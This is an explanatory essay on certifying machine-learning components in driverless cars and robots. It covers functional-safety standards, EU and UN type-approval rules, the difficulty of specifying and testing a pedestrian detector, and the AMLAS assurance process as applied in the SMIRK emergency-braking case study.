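# Does the lack of accepted development methods and lifecycles limit the certification of AI-based autonomous vehicles and robots?

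## What certification requires and what machine learning changes

Certification is written assurance, usually from a third party, that a product or a process meets stated requirements. Aircraft, trains, lifts and cars all need some form of it before the public may use them. For decades that assurance has rested partly on tests of the finished product and partly on a check of how the maker developed it, from the first list of hazards to the last test report. Driverless cars and autonomous robots are hard to assess this way because some of their most important software is trained on data instead of written line by line by engineers. The field has no generally accepted way of developing such software. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether this prevents approval or only makes it more laborious.

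### Who certifies what

The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) uses the strict definition from the standard ISO/IEC 17000, a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that a product has been shown to fulfil its requirements. A maker's own statement counts as a declaration instead. The standard's wording, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, adds that an attestation is not in itself a legal guarantee. In everyday use, engineers apply "certification" more loosely to any approval that a product needs before use.

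In Europe, a public authority certifies cars. The framework regulation of the European Union (2024) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant rules. The authority examines the type once, and the maker then builds copies of it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies this procedure to automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task.

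In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own products against the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles, according to its handbook *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025). Manufacturers must use "reasonable care" when certifying and risk civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation. NHTSA periodically tests vehicles for compliance. If no federal standard applies to a product, the manufacturer does not have to certify it, as NHTSA explained in response to a question about seat covers.

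Industrial machinery, which includes most robots, has its own rules. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for six higher-risk categories, according to a European Parliament summary. One of these categories is safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

### Why the process counts as evidence

Nobody can test a safety-critical product for long enough to show that it meets its target failure rate. In a 2023 survey of the engineering literature, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues put the dangerous-failure rate for the most critical systems in the range of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or one failure in about 114,000 years. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's regulation suggests a less strict 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one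 death in about 1,140 years of nonstop driving. This figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

Failures come from two sources. Random errors, such as a flipped memory bit, have physical causes, and engineers can estimate how often they occur and install a spare component. Systematic errors come from people and their tools, such as a forgotten requirement, a wrong unit or a compiler bug. A systematic error is present in every copy of the product, including the spare, and appears whenever the triggering conditions arise. Engineers therefore try to prevent these errors with prescribed methods of specification, review and testing, and assessors ask for records proving that the team used them. No formula can show that a code review achieves a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, so confidence in these methods rests on decades of industrial practice,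 a history that software produced by training lacks.

European law explicitly requires authorities to inspect the development process. Under the European Commission's regulation, the authority must check that the maker developed the system "according to the development process/method declared by the manufacturer". It also audits the maker's safety management system and issues a certificate that is valid for at most three years. This system consists of the organisation's rules, roles and processes for managing safety over the product's life. The regulation requires a documented process and a hazard analysis, and it offers several analytical methods as options, but it lets the maker choose the lifecycle.

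### Pedestrian braking through the V-model

A development lifecycle is the prescribed sequence of steps, with their methods, tools and records, from requirements to retirement. ISO 26262 is the main reference for the electronics and software in cars. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how carmakers might verify machine learning, describes it as the automotive derivative of IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial equipment. Both standards deal with functional safety, which means freedom from unacceptable risk caused by faults in electronics and software. ISO 26262 follows the V-model, named for the shape of its diagram. A team turns requirements into design and design into code down the left arm of the V, then works up the right arm, testing each level of the product against the matching level on the left.

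For a driverless car that has to brake for pedestrians, the development team starts with a hazard analysis and finds at least two ways the braking function could cause harm. The car could fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it could brake hard when nobody is there and be hit from behind. For each hazard, the team rates how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still avert the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. IEC 61508 has a similar scale from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and aviation has one from DAL E to DAL A. With no driver on board to brake instead, failing to brake for a pedestrian would plausibly be rated ASIL D.

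Each hazard leads to a safety goal, here "do not hit a pedestrian whom the car could have avoided". Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain that the goal inherits the integrity level of its hazard, as does every requirement that the team derives from the goal. The level determines how much rigour the standard demands. For instance, the standard highly recommends an independent parallel channel in the software architecture at ASIL D, but neither recommends nor discourages one at ASIL A.

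The European regulation also sets numerical requirements. The car must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at any vehicle speed up to 60 km/h. For people who suddenly enter the car's path, the regulation sets a time to collision above which the car must avoid hitting them. That time is v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2, where v is the closing speed, β the deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time until the brakes reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At 60 km/h the result is 1.64 seconds, or roughly 27 metres of road. The rule applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so the software has about 0.8 seconds to recognise a person between first sight and the start of braking.

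The architects then divide the work among components. One detects pedestrians in the camera image, another estimates distance and closing speed, and another decides when to brake. The next level down is the unit design, where, according to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), engineers specify each unit's inputs, outputs, error handling and behaviour in enough detail for a programmer to code it. The braking decision may take a page of code, which a reviewer can check against the unit design to see whether the braking threshold is right.

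The team then works up the right arm of the V. It tests each unit against its design, the assembled software against the architecture and the software requirements, and finally the car against the safety goal, on a track with a dummy moving into its path. The European authority or its technical service also runs its own checks, including feeding false signals into individual units to simulate a fault and observing how the car reacts. If the documents, the audit and the tests satisfy the authority, it approves the vehicle type and the maker may put it into service. The maker remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

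Each test should trace back to a requirement, and each requirement to a hazard. An assessor can then see why a line of code exists by tracing it to an injury it helps prevent.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, but many accidents can happen without a malfunction. For example, a detector may miss a woman in a dark coat crossing at dusk with the low sun behind her because its design is inadequate for that light. This can happen even when the camera meets its specification, the processor computes correctly and the code matches the design.

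Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which has its own standard, ISO 21448. The European Commission's regulation calls much the same idea "operational safety". It mentions false and missed detections, fog, shadows, sunlight and foreseeable misuse by people in or around the vehicle. A manufacturer seeking approval has to cover both faults and hazards that arise without a fault in one safety concept.

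Hand-written detectors also miss people, so the problem predates machine learning. But the shortcomings are concentrated in perception, where engineers have largely stopped writing the rules by hand.

### Replacing the written detector with a trained one

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that the drafters of ISO 26262 assumed software would be programmed or generated from models. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data. Pedestrian detectors are usually trained by supervised learning. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) describes this as learning the relation between data and labels well enough to label new data accurately. People mark the pedestrians in a large collection of street images. An algorithm then adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network, step by step,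 to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the labels. Engineers keep some labelled images out of training and use them to estimate how often the finished detector makes mistakes.

Salay and colleagues argue that developers give up readable code for machine learning because nobody can write a complete specification. "Pedestrian" is a human category that rules capture only in part and that people learn partly from examples. It includes a man pushing a bicycle and a child in a dinosaur costume. Engineers can still specify some properties (they suggest requiring that a pedestrian be under nine feet tall, which filters out some false alarms), but most of the specification is implicit in the training images. The training set therefore replaces a written specification on the left arm of the V, and it is always incomplete. It may also contain too few dangerous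 situations, which matter most but are rare.

Everyone involved knows in advance that a machine-learned component will sometimes be wrong. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues find that 99% accuracy, which counts as excellent in ordinary AI work, is several orders of magnitude short of the failure rates used in safety engineering. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a detector with 99% accuracy would get 360 of them wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, because one missed image rarely matters if the detector finds the pedestrian in the next. However, the errors are not spread evenly. A fixed network typically gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a person in a certain coat and a certain light in one frame, it may well miss them in the next twenty. These errors behave like systematic ones, and a second copy of the same network would repeat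 them. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend redundant detectors with different models and different training sets.

It is also unclear whether a missed pedestrian now counts as a fault. Salay and colleagues include flaws in the training set among the faults that ISO 26262 should help to find, but under the European definitions a missed detection is an example of harm without a fault. A team can classify the same accident either way, depending on whether it regards the images missing from the training set as a mistake in development or as a limit of the design.

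Makers limit the problem by restricting the system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. For example, an ODD might cover urban roads at up to 60 km/h when there is no snow. The maker has to show that the car is safe within the ODD, and the car must recognise when it reaches the limit and stop if necessary.

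However, a vehicle can stay within its ODD and still encounter conditions that its training data did not cover. Suppose the team collected its images in a southern city between April and October, and the service then opens in Hamburg in November. The conditions are still within the ODD, since the roads are urban, the speed is under 60 km/h and there is no snow. But people wear dark hooded coats, and wet asphalt reflects the headlights into the camera. Such a difference between a component's training data and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. After the shift, the error rate measured on the held-back images is a poor guide to performance.

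### Four views of the gap

In 2023 Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found that no structured development approach, method or tool for AI-based safety-critical systems was generally accepted, although several standards were in draft or newly published. Regulators have nevertheless gone ahead. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers' duties include audited safety management systems and continuous monitoring after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also document a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that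 the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Testing under the rules takes place in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). In a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

There are roughly four views on how the missing lifecycle affects approval. Some engineers think learned components cannot be certified until the field accepts a lifecycle for them, because assessors have no agreed standard for judging the maker's work. Others think such a lifecycle can be written, with data collection and training as controlled steps alongside the familiar ones. Advocates of the safety case would let makers choose their own methods and have assessors judge the maker's argument that the system is safe and the evidence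 for it. Others would rely mainly on road performance and accept a long enough record of safe driving as sufficient proof, however the maker built the car.

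## The view that certification is blocked without an accepted lifecycle

The case for a block starts with the assessor, who has to sign a statement that a product is safe enough and needs grounds for signing it. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four steps:

1. Testing cannot show the very low failure rates that safety-critical products need, so assessors rely on evidence of disciplined development.
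2. The accepted disciplines assume a written specification, code that engineers can trace back to it, and a measure of how much of the software the tests have exercised.
3. Learned components have none of these in the sense that the standards require.
4. An assessor therefore has no agreed basis for approving a product whose safety depends on a learned component.

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) call the underlying idea process-based certification, meaning that completing a prescribed development process counts as assurance that the product meets its requirements. Their French working group, which had members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the railway company SNCF, found that most current standards work this way.

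The alternative is property-based certification, in which the maker shows that the product has a fixed set of properties, regardless of how it was built. The US Federal Aviation Administration began work on such a set in 2016 and settled on three: the intended functions must be correct and complete, the implementation must match them, and nothing else in the implementation may have an unacceptable effect on safety. Delseny and colleagues judged these properties too abstract to use without refinement. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, noted that the properties came without a clear checklist and that few seemed to have adopted them. At least in 2021, then, a maker that could not follow the established process had no settled alternative.

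### The pedestrian detector at each step

Machine learning changes little at the level of the whole vehicle, where the safety goal and the track test stay the same. The difficulty starts when the team has to write requirements for the detector alone. A tester cannot check "detect every pedestrian" until someone defines a pedestrian, and the team chose machine learning because it could not write that definition.

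SafeTRANS, a German competence cluster for transport safety, drew up the research plan *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) with companies including Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen. The roadmap gives an example of what data can leave out. If the data labels people only as pedestrians, without separating adults from children, the car may predict that everyone will look for traffic before stepping into the road, which a child running after a ball does not do. A careful reviewer might notice that omission in the labelling instructions, but nobody can find every other omission by looking through a million street images.

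The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as an incomplete specification, as Salay and colleagues do. To fill the gaps, engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get an answer between their labels, which is hard to ensure with some learning algorithms. According to Finding 3-4, designers should specify how much training data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary, and they need new tools to do so. For pedestrians, the dimensions might be height, clothing, walking speed and lighting. A team could fully meet such a requirement and still build a detector that misses a woman in a dark coat at dusk, because the requirement doesn't specify what the network will learn from the data.

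The architects also have to divide the vehicle's safety target among its components. Suppose they require the detector to be right in 99% of images, and the team tests it on 100 pedestrians who each appear in 20 consecutive images. The requirement allows 20 errors in those 2,000 images, so two detectors could each make 20 errors and pass with the same score. One misses 20 different people for a tenth of a second each, and the car still brakes in time for all of them. The other misses the same person in all 20 of his images, and the car hits him.

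Engineers normally avoid this trap because they know how each type of component tends to fail and can write its requirements accordingly. SafeTRANS lists two open problems for learned components: writing such requirements, and verifying each component separately then combining the results into a guarantee for the whole system. Engineers routinely do the second with conventional components, but nobody yet understands well enough how the properties of learned components combine.

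Swedish engineers ran into similar uncertainties in six workshops held for *Safely Entering the Deep*. They could not settle whether ISO 26262 should treat a neural network as a single software unit or as a larger component, or which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements. They also asked whether a wrong classification might count as a hardware failure. That would allow the standard's numerical targets for hardware failures to be applied to a network's error rate, but those targets are meant for random faults, and a network's errors behave more like systematic ones.

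The next steps are unit design and code inspection. For a neural network, the design documents record the layers, the loss function and the training settings. Teams typically choose these by trial and error, according to *Safely Entering the Deep*, and often start from a well-known network and tune it to their problem. An inspector can still check the code that runs the finished network, which is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and Delseny and colleagues think existing standards can cover that part. But the network tells a pedestrian from a lamp post using its parameters, and a large network has hundreds of millions of them. An inspector cannot identify the wrong one, so the chain that should lead from a line of code back to an injury stops at this step.

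On the right arm of the V, testers measure coverage, the share of the software that their tests have exercised. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, includes a demanding version in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if a person is in the path and the time to collision is below the threshold", three tests are enough. In one, both conditions hold and the car brakes. In each of the other two, a different condition fails and the car does not brake. If part of the code never runs during testing, the team knows it has more to do. With a neural network, almost any single image runs nearly all the code, so full coverage takes almost no effort and is no evidence that the testing was thorough. The workshop participants asked what sufficient coverage would mean for a network and left the question open.

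Testers of ordinary software also let one input stand for many. A braking rule that works at a time to collision of 1.0 seconds will presumably work at 1.1, because the code treats both values alike. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to group images this way for a neural network. Without such groups, even a very large set of test images covers only a tiny fraction of what the camera could see.

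That leaves the error rate on held-back images, which is an average. If 500 of 100,000 test images show people in dark clothing at dusk, a detector that misses all of them and makes no other mistake scores 99.5%. Training makes such results more likely, because an algorithm that minimises the average loss gains more from common cases than from rare ones. The score may also depend on an incidental feature of the images. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

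Two findings in the Academies' report follow from this. Finding 3-1 attributes the significant error rates of learned components partly to their statistical nature and partly to incomplete sensing, such as when an object is hidden from the camera. Finding 3-8 concludes that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

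The last step is change control. Suppose the service in Hamburg reports that the detector has repeatedly missed pedestrians in hooded coats. To fix a fault in hand-written code, an engineer would change a rule, list the functions that depend on it and repeat their tests. To fix the detector, the team adds pictures of hooded coats to the training data and retrains it, which can alter every parameter in the network. The new version may detect pedestrians in hooded coats but miss cyclists whom the old one detected. Since nobody can list in advance what the change will affect, the cautious course is to repeat all the tests after every update.

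Updates will also be frequent, because vehicles on open roads keep encountering things that the training data lacked. The National Academies consider a continuing loop of data collection and retraining a requirement for systems that work there. SafeTRANS adds that a safety argument can lapse even if the software stays the same, when something new and relevant to safety appears in the surroundings. A book sponsored by NASA in 2006, which *Safely Entering the Deep* summarises, already called for engineers to track versions of the training data, the network architecture and the learning algorithm.

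### What engineers and researchers have reported

The Swedish workshops included researchers, Volvo's car and truck makers, and two engineering firms. The participants concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). Much of the discussion concerned a simple camera system for detecting animals. Even for that system, participants tended to use "robustness" to mean something you can trust, which testers could not turn into a pass criterion. They thought writing verifiable low-level requirements was among the hardest problems.

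The same project surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, mostly in Europe and mostly from the car and aerospace industries. Of these, 29 said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. The survey is nine years old and its sample was small. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

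One result does not fit well with the view that the missing lifecycle blocks certification. When the researchers asked engineers which kinds of solution looked promising, simulated test cases ranked first and process guidelines ranked fourth of five. If the missing lifecycle were the main obstacle, engineers would probably have shown more enthusiasm for guidelines. But they may have thought guidelines were premature, or, like many engineers, they may have preferred a tool to a document.

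Tambon and colleagues selected 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 on topics such as robustness, uncertainty and formal verification. They stated in 2021 that no certification method existed for machine-learning software. They meant strict, third-party certification, so their statement does not rule out looser forms of approval. It is also now dated. For example, they listed ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, as under development, and ISO published it in 2024.

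Their diagnosis of the research has probably held up better. Researchers mostly studied the topics separately, on a narrow range of datasets and models, but an assessor needs all the properties in one product. *Safely Entering the Deep* found a related gap in an earlier, smaller set of 64 papers, none of which proposed solutions for specifying requirements or integrating learned and conventional components. The pedestrian detector's first problems arise in these two areas.

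SafeTRANS comes closest to stating the view outright. In its roadmap, it refers to fundamental barriers that "currently block certifiability" and finds that established lifecycles and standards such as IEC 61508 were designed for software without AI. This carries some weight because the industrial contributors build the products in question. But SafeTRANS first submitted the roadmap to the German research ministry in December 2021 together with plans for a national research centre on the subject, so it had reason to emphasise unsolved problems.

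Delseny and colleagues did something more useful than collecting opinions. They looked for cases in which authorities had already certified technology with similar difficulties, and they found three candidates:

- **Kalman filters**, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, depend on statistics and empirical data much as learned components do. Aviation accepts them under a standard written for that one function, with detailed rules on the type and number of tests. The filters have few inputs, however, and engineers have physical models of the errors.
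- **Worst-case execution times**, the longest that a program may take to run, are now estimated statistically on complex processors. But engineers support the statistics with an analysis of the hardware and software, which they cannot yet do to the same degree for a neural network.
- **Commercial processors** are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Assessors take confidence from years of widespread use and a falling number of known defects, and from a strict definition of the instructions that a processor accepts. A detector made for one car has neither the long history nor the well-defined inputs.

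The working group concluded that none of these practices transfers easily. Still, the filters show that authorities will certify a statistical method when someone writes a standard narrow enough to fit it. Applying this approach to machine learning would require a separate standard for each function, such as pedestrian detection.

In 2025 the National Academies concluded that the V-model still needs to change to accommodate learned components. Their finding 3-8, though, complicates the argument that the lack of an accepted lifecycle blocks certification. If current components are not accurate enough in rare conditions, an assessor would have reason to refuse them even under an accepted lifecycle. The missing lifecycle and the shortcomings of the technology are separate obstacles, but much of the evidence for the first is also evidence for the second.

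### Whether a disciplined process shows that a product is safe

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from careful development to a safe product. Delseny and colleagues explain the reasoning behind integrity levels: stricter development rules should leave fewer engineering mistakes in the product, until the remaining ones pose an acceptable risk. Long experience supports this inference for ordinary software, but a learned detector can be dangerous even if nobody on the team made a mistake.

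Suppose, as an invented example, that engineering mistakes would cause 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour and the detector's statistical errors would cause 10⁻³. The European Commission's indicative limit is 10⁻⁷. A perfect process would remove all the engineering mistakes but only lower the total from 0.001001 to 0.001 deaths per hour, which is still 10,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, the maker would need a safeguard outside the network that prevents all but one in 10,000 of the deaths.

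Delseny and colleagues draw the same distinction without the numbers. Where a model's uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk, they consider reducing engineering faults through standards "not relevant" and call for an independent safeguard in the surrounding system. Where the uncertainty is of the same order as the acceptable risk, engineering faults and model errors both count, and the team has to follow the standards as well. Where the uncertainty is far below the acceptable risk, engineering faults dominate and the existing standards are enough. The value of a disciplined process therefore depends on the model's error rate, which following the process does not measure.

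Defenders of the process can accept all this, because they need to claim only that discipline is necessary, and they have a good argument for that. Delseny and colleagues explain that if a team could prove mathematically that a component meets its top-level requirements, an assessor might excuse it from some of the intermediate steps, but that those steps need more effort when the final tests are weak. Nobody can prove that a pedestrian detector works, and the available tests cover little of what it will encounter, so by this reasoning it needs more process evidence than ordinary software does.

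Assessors also need development records to interpret test results. A score on held-back images is meaningful only if the team kept those images out of training, labelled them correctly and tested the version it later installed in the car. A developer who adjusts the network forty times until it does well on the test images will report an excellent score, and the assessor cannot tell from the score how he got it. Even people who would judge a detector purely by its performance therefore need some control over how the maker measured that performance.

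This reply works, but its conclusion is weaker than that of the original argument. It shows that an assessor needs trustworthy records of data, training and testing. An assessor can demand these from a single maker before the industry has agreed on a lifecycle.

Delseny and colleagues tried to work out which steps an accepted lifecycle should contain by tracing how each choice an engineer makes during training affects safety. Some bad choices are easy to recognise. For example, if an engineer sets all the initial parameters of a network to zero, the units in a layer compute the same thing and receive the same corrections, so they never learn different functions. But the group found that training was too opaque and complex to trace the effects of choices on the safety of the whole system. It instead traced their effects on intermediate properties such as robustness.

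SafeTRANS similarly reports that engineers can hardly estimate how much many of their risk-reduction methods reduce risk. A committee could still agree on a sequence of steps for assessors to check against, but agreement would not make the steps effective. Evidence that they work would have to come from products already in service, and under the argument for a block, no product could enter service without an accepted lifecycle. Delseny and colleagues describe established standards as the result of careful, incremental work among engineers and regulators. That history suggests that approval and lifecycle can develop together, starting with less critical uses.

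### Products and rules outside the argument

Engineers can write down a specification for some learned components. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, so a team can read its whole behaviour from the finished tree and give it to a programmer as requirements, but trees are little help with camera images. Researchers have also used a mathematical method called Reluplex to check a neural network that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that it gives no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. Delseny and colleagues call this a success but note that the method handles only moderately sized networks and properties that engineers can express as linear combinations of variables. Engineers can express the other aircraft's relative height this way, but not the presence of a pedestrian in an image. The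 National Academies confirm that engineers still do not know how to specify such things formally.

Restricting the environment can also remove the problem. Trains on line 1 of the Paris Metro run without drivers, and the track and stations keep people out of their way. SafeTRANS uses the line as an example of a narrow ODD and considers approval comparatively straightforward for systems of this kind. These trains can do without a pedestrian detector, so nobody has to certify one. The argument that certification is blocked therefore applies to learned perception in places the maker cannot close off, where most of the commercial interest in driverless cars lies.

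For cars, the final step of the argument is also legally doubtful. Carmakers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily, as Delseny and colleagues point out, and the European Commission's regulation lets the maker declare its own development process. An authority may find that process unconvincing, but no rule obliges it to refuse a vehicle because the industry lacks a common lifecycle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal assessor has to find a basis for approval before sale. The manufacturer has to satisfy itself without an agreed method, and may later have to satisfy a court.

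The rules for European railways come closer to blocking certification. The software standard EN 50128 includes a role for AI in tasks such as predicting faults and supporting maintenance, but only at SIL 0, below the four safety integrity levels, and does not recommend AI at any higher level. An obstacle detector for a driverless train on an open line would need a higher level, so a maker following the standard would have to leave out machine learning.

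Yet the railway rules also provide for products that do not fit them. A manufacturer with an "innovative solution" can submit a list of every departure from the European technical specifications to the European Commission, which may consult the EU's railway agency. The manufacturer has to argue its case without an accepted method to point to. If the Commission approves, the railway sector develops a new specification and assessment method for the product, and the approval counts as a statement of compliance in the meantime. If the Commission refuses, the manufacturer cannot use the solution.

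## The view that a lifecycle for machine learning can be written

Engineers who expect an accepted lifecycle to emerge argue that developing a network already follows a sequence of steps, from collecting images to installing the model in a car. Assessors lack an agreed list of what each step must deliver and which records should prove it, but a committee can write one, and several groups have been working on this for years. On this view, the V-model's difficulty with learned components is a reason to add steps to it, and approval has to wait only until those steps are written.

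### AMLAS, from hazard to deployment

One of the most detailed attempts comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process that runs alongside development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version with 18 activities and illustrates the process with a network that detects stop signs. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument template in which a main claim is supported by narrower claims, and those by documents as evidence. Together, the six arguments form a safety case for the learned component.

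The team begins with scoping, which uses the safety requirements of the whole vehicle and descriptions of the vehicle, its surroundings and the component's job. In a hypothetical case, the car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one of them, or 0.5%. The camera photographs each sign many times, so the team also has to work out how many of those images the detector must get right for the car to stop in time.

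In the York example, the output is three requirements. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The descriptions serve as evidence, and the argument includes an explicit assumption that the vehicle's hazard analysis was correct.

In the second stage, the team translates these requirements into quantities it can measure on a model. AMLAS requires at least one for performance and one for robustness (whether the model still works when conditions vary). The team supports its choice with an expert review or a simulation showing that a model with these properties would keep the vehicle safe. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects missed, false and badly placed detections, and require at least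 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Their choice of a single score is odd because they also warn that a single threshold can rarely capture safety. A team using it would still have to show that a detector scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements, a check that Paterson and colleagues describe but don't carry out.

Data management comes next. From the model's requirements, the team derives requirements for the data under four headings:

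- **Relevance:** the images resemble what the car's camera will see.
- **Completeness:** they cover the specified conditions.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are right.
- **Balance:** each type of object appears often enough.

The team then produces three separate datasets, one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification. The evidence is a report justifying the data requirements, a log of how the team generated the data and the results of checking the data. In the York example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

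In the fourth stage, the team trains candidate models on the development data, tests them on the second dataset and selects one. The outputs are the model and a log of each important choice and the reason for it, and the test results are the evidence. This log, together with verification data that the developers have never used, resolves the earlier worry about a network tuned to its test images.

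The next stage is independent verification, in which testers who did not develop the model run it on the third dataset. This dataset should contain an unusually large share of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The tests produce a set of results for each requirement. The evidence can also include mathematical proof, for example that fog below a certain density never changes the network's answer on any image in the verification set, but such proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

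In the last stage, deployment, the team takes the verified model, the description of the car and the specification of the computer that will run the model, and lists all its assumptions about them. It then tests the installed component and plans how to monitor it in service. In the York example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's parameters less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on that computer. The evidence from this stage is the list of assumptions, the integration tests and the monitoring plan.

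### SMIRK, a complete safety case in a simulator

The best public test of AMLAS is a Swedish study, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied the 2021 version to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the code, the data and the whole safety case. They believe they were the first people other than AMLAS's developers to use it comprehensively.

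SMIRK runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data. The cage uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests the object is unfamiliar, so SMIRK does not brake for it. If the image passes, SMIRK brakes at full power.

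The ODD is deliberately small. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

A hazard workshop identified the same two dangers as for the driverless car discussed earlier, missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily. SMIRK only assists a human driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do nothing about sudden braking. The limits therefore allow the component to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of images, but to report false ones within 80 metres in only 0.1%. A driverless car would have nobody to brake for a missed pedestrian, so these limits could not simply be reused there.

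Another requirement is that the detector must miss a pedestrian no more than once in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images. This partly addresses the problem that two detectors can have the same score even though one of them keeps missing the same person.

The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the team scripted 616 walks for each, varying speed, angle and distance. The team trained the network on two men and a woman, and reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification. It also placed simple shapes such as cones and cubes in the road to see whether the car would brake for them. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification on 208,884 images.

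Without the cage, the detector reported 330 false pedestrians in the 158,066 images within 80 metres, or 0.21%, twice the limit. The team had chosen the confidence threshold to meet the limit on the development images, but it did not work well enough on unfamiliar figures and shapes. With the cage, the false detections fell to 23, or 0.015%, and none was of a simple shape.

The cage, which was meant to stop the car braking for cones, also rejected real pedestrians. It raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 (0.18%) to 2,927 (3.2%). That is still below the 7% limit, so SMIRK passed. In the published breakdown, the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, presumably because the autoencoder's training images included no one dressed like him. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, but with the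 cage on, the detector missed the child in 294 images within 80 metres and the construction worker in about 2,600.

The requirement on five-image sequences is also inconsistent with the table of results. The written requirement allows more than one miss in up to 1% of sequences, but the table uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK with the cage reached 2.3%, so it passes under the table's limit but would fail the requirement as written.

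The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23, including all four with the construction worker. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The test still counted as a pass, because the requirement was to start braking. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked.

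Borg and colleagues claim that their safety case is complete and its evidence sufficient for the learned component within this ODD. They don't claim this for real roads, and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They did not systematically analyse how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle, but expect the data and deployment stages to change most. They also acknowledge that all pedestrians gave the same radar signal and that the autoencoder was too unreliable to use within 10 metres. Reviewers for the journal examined the safety case, but a certification body would have had more at stake. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

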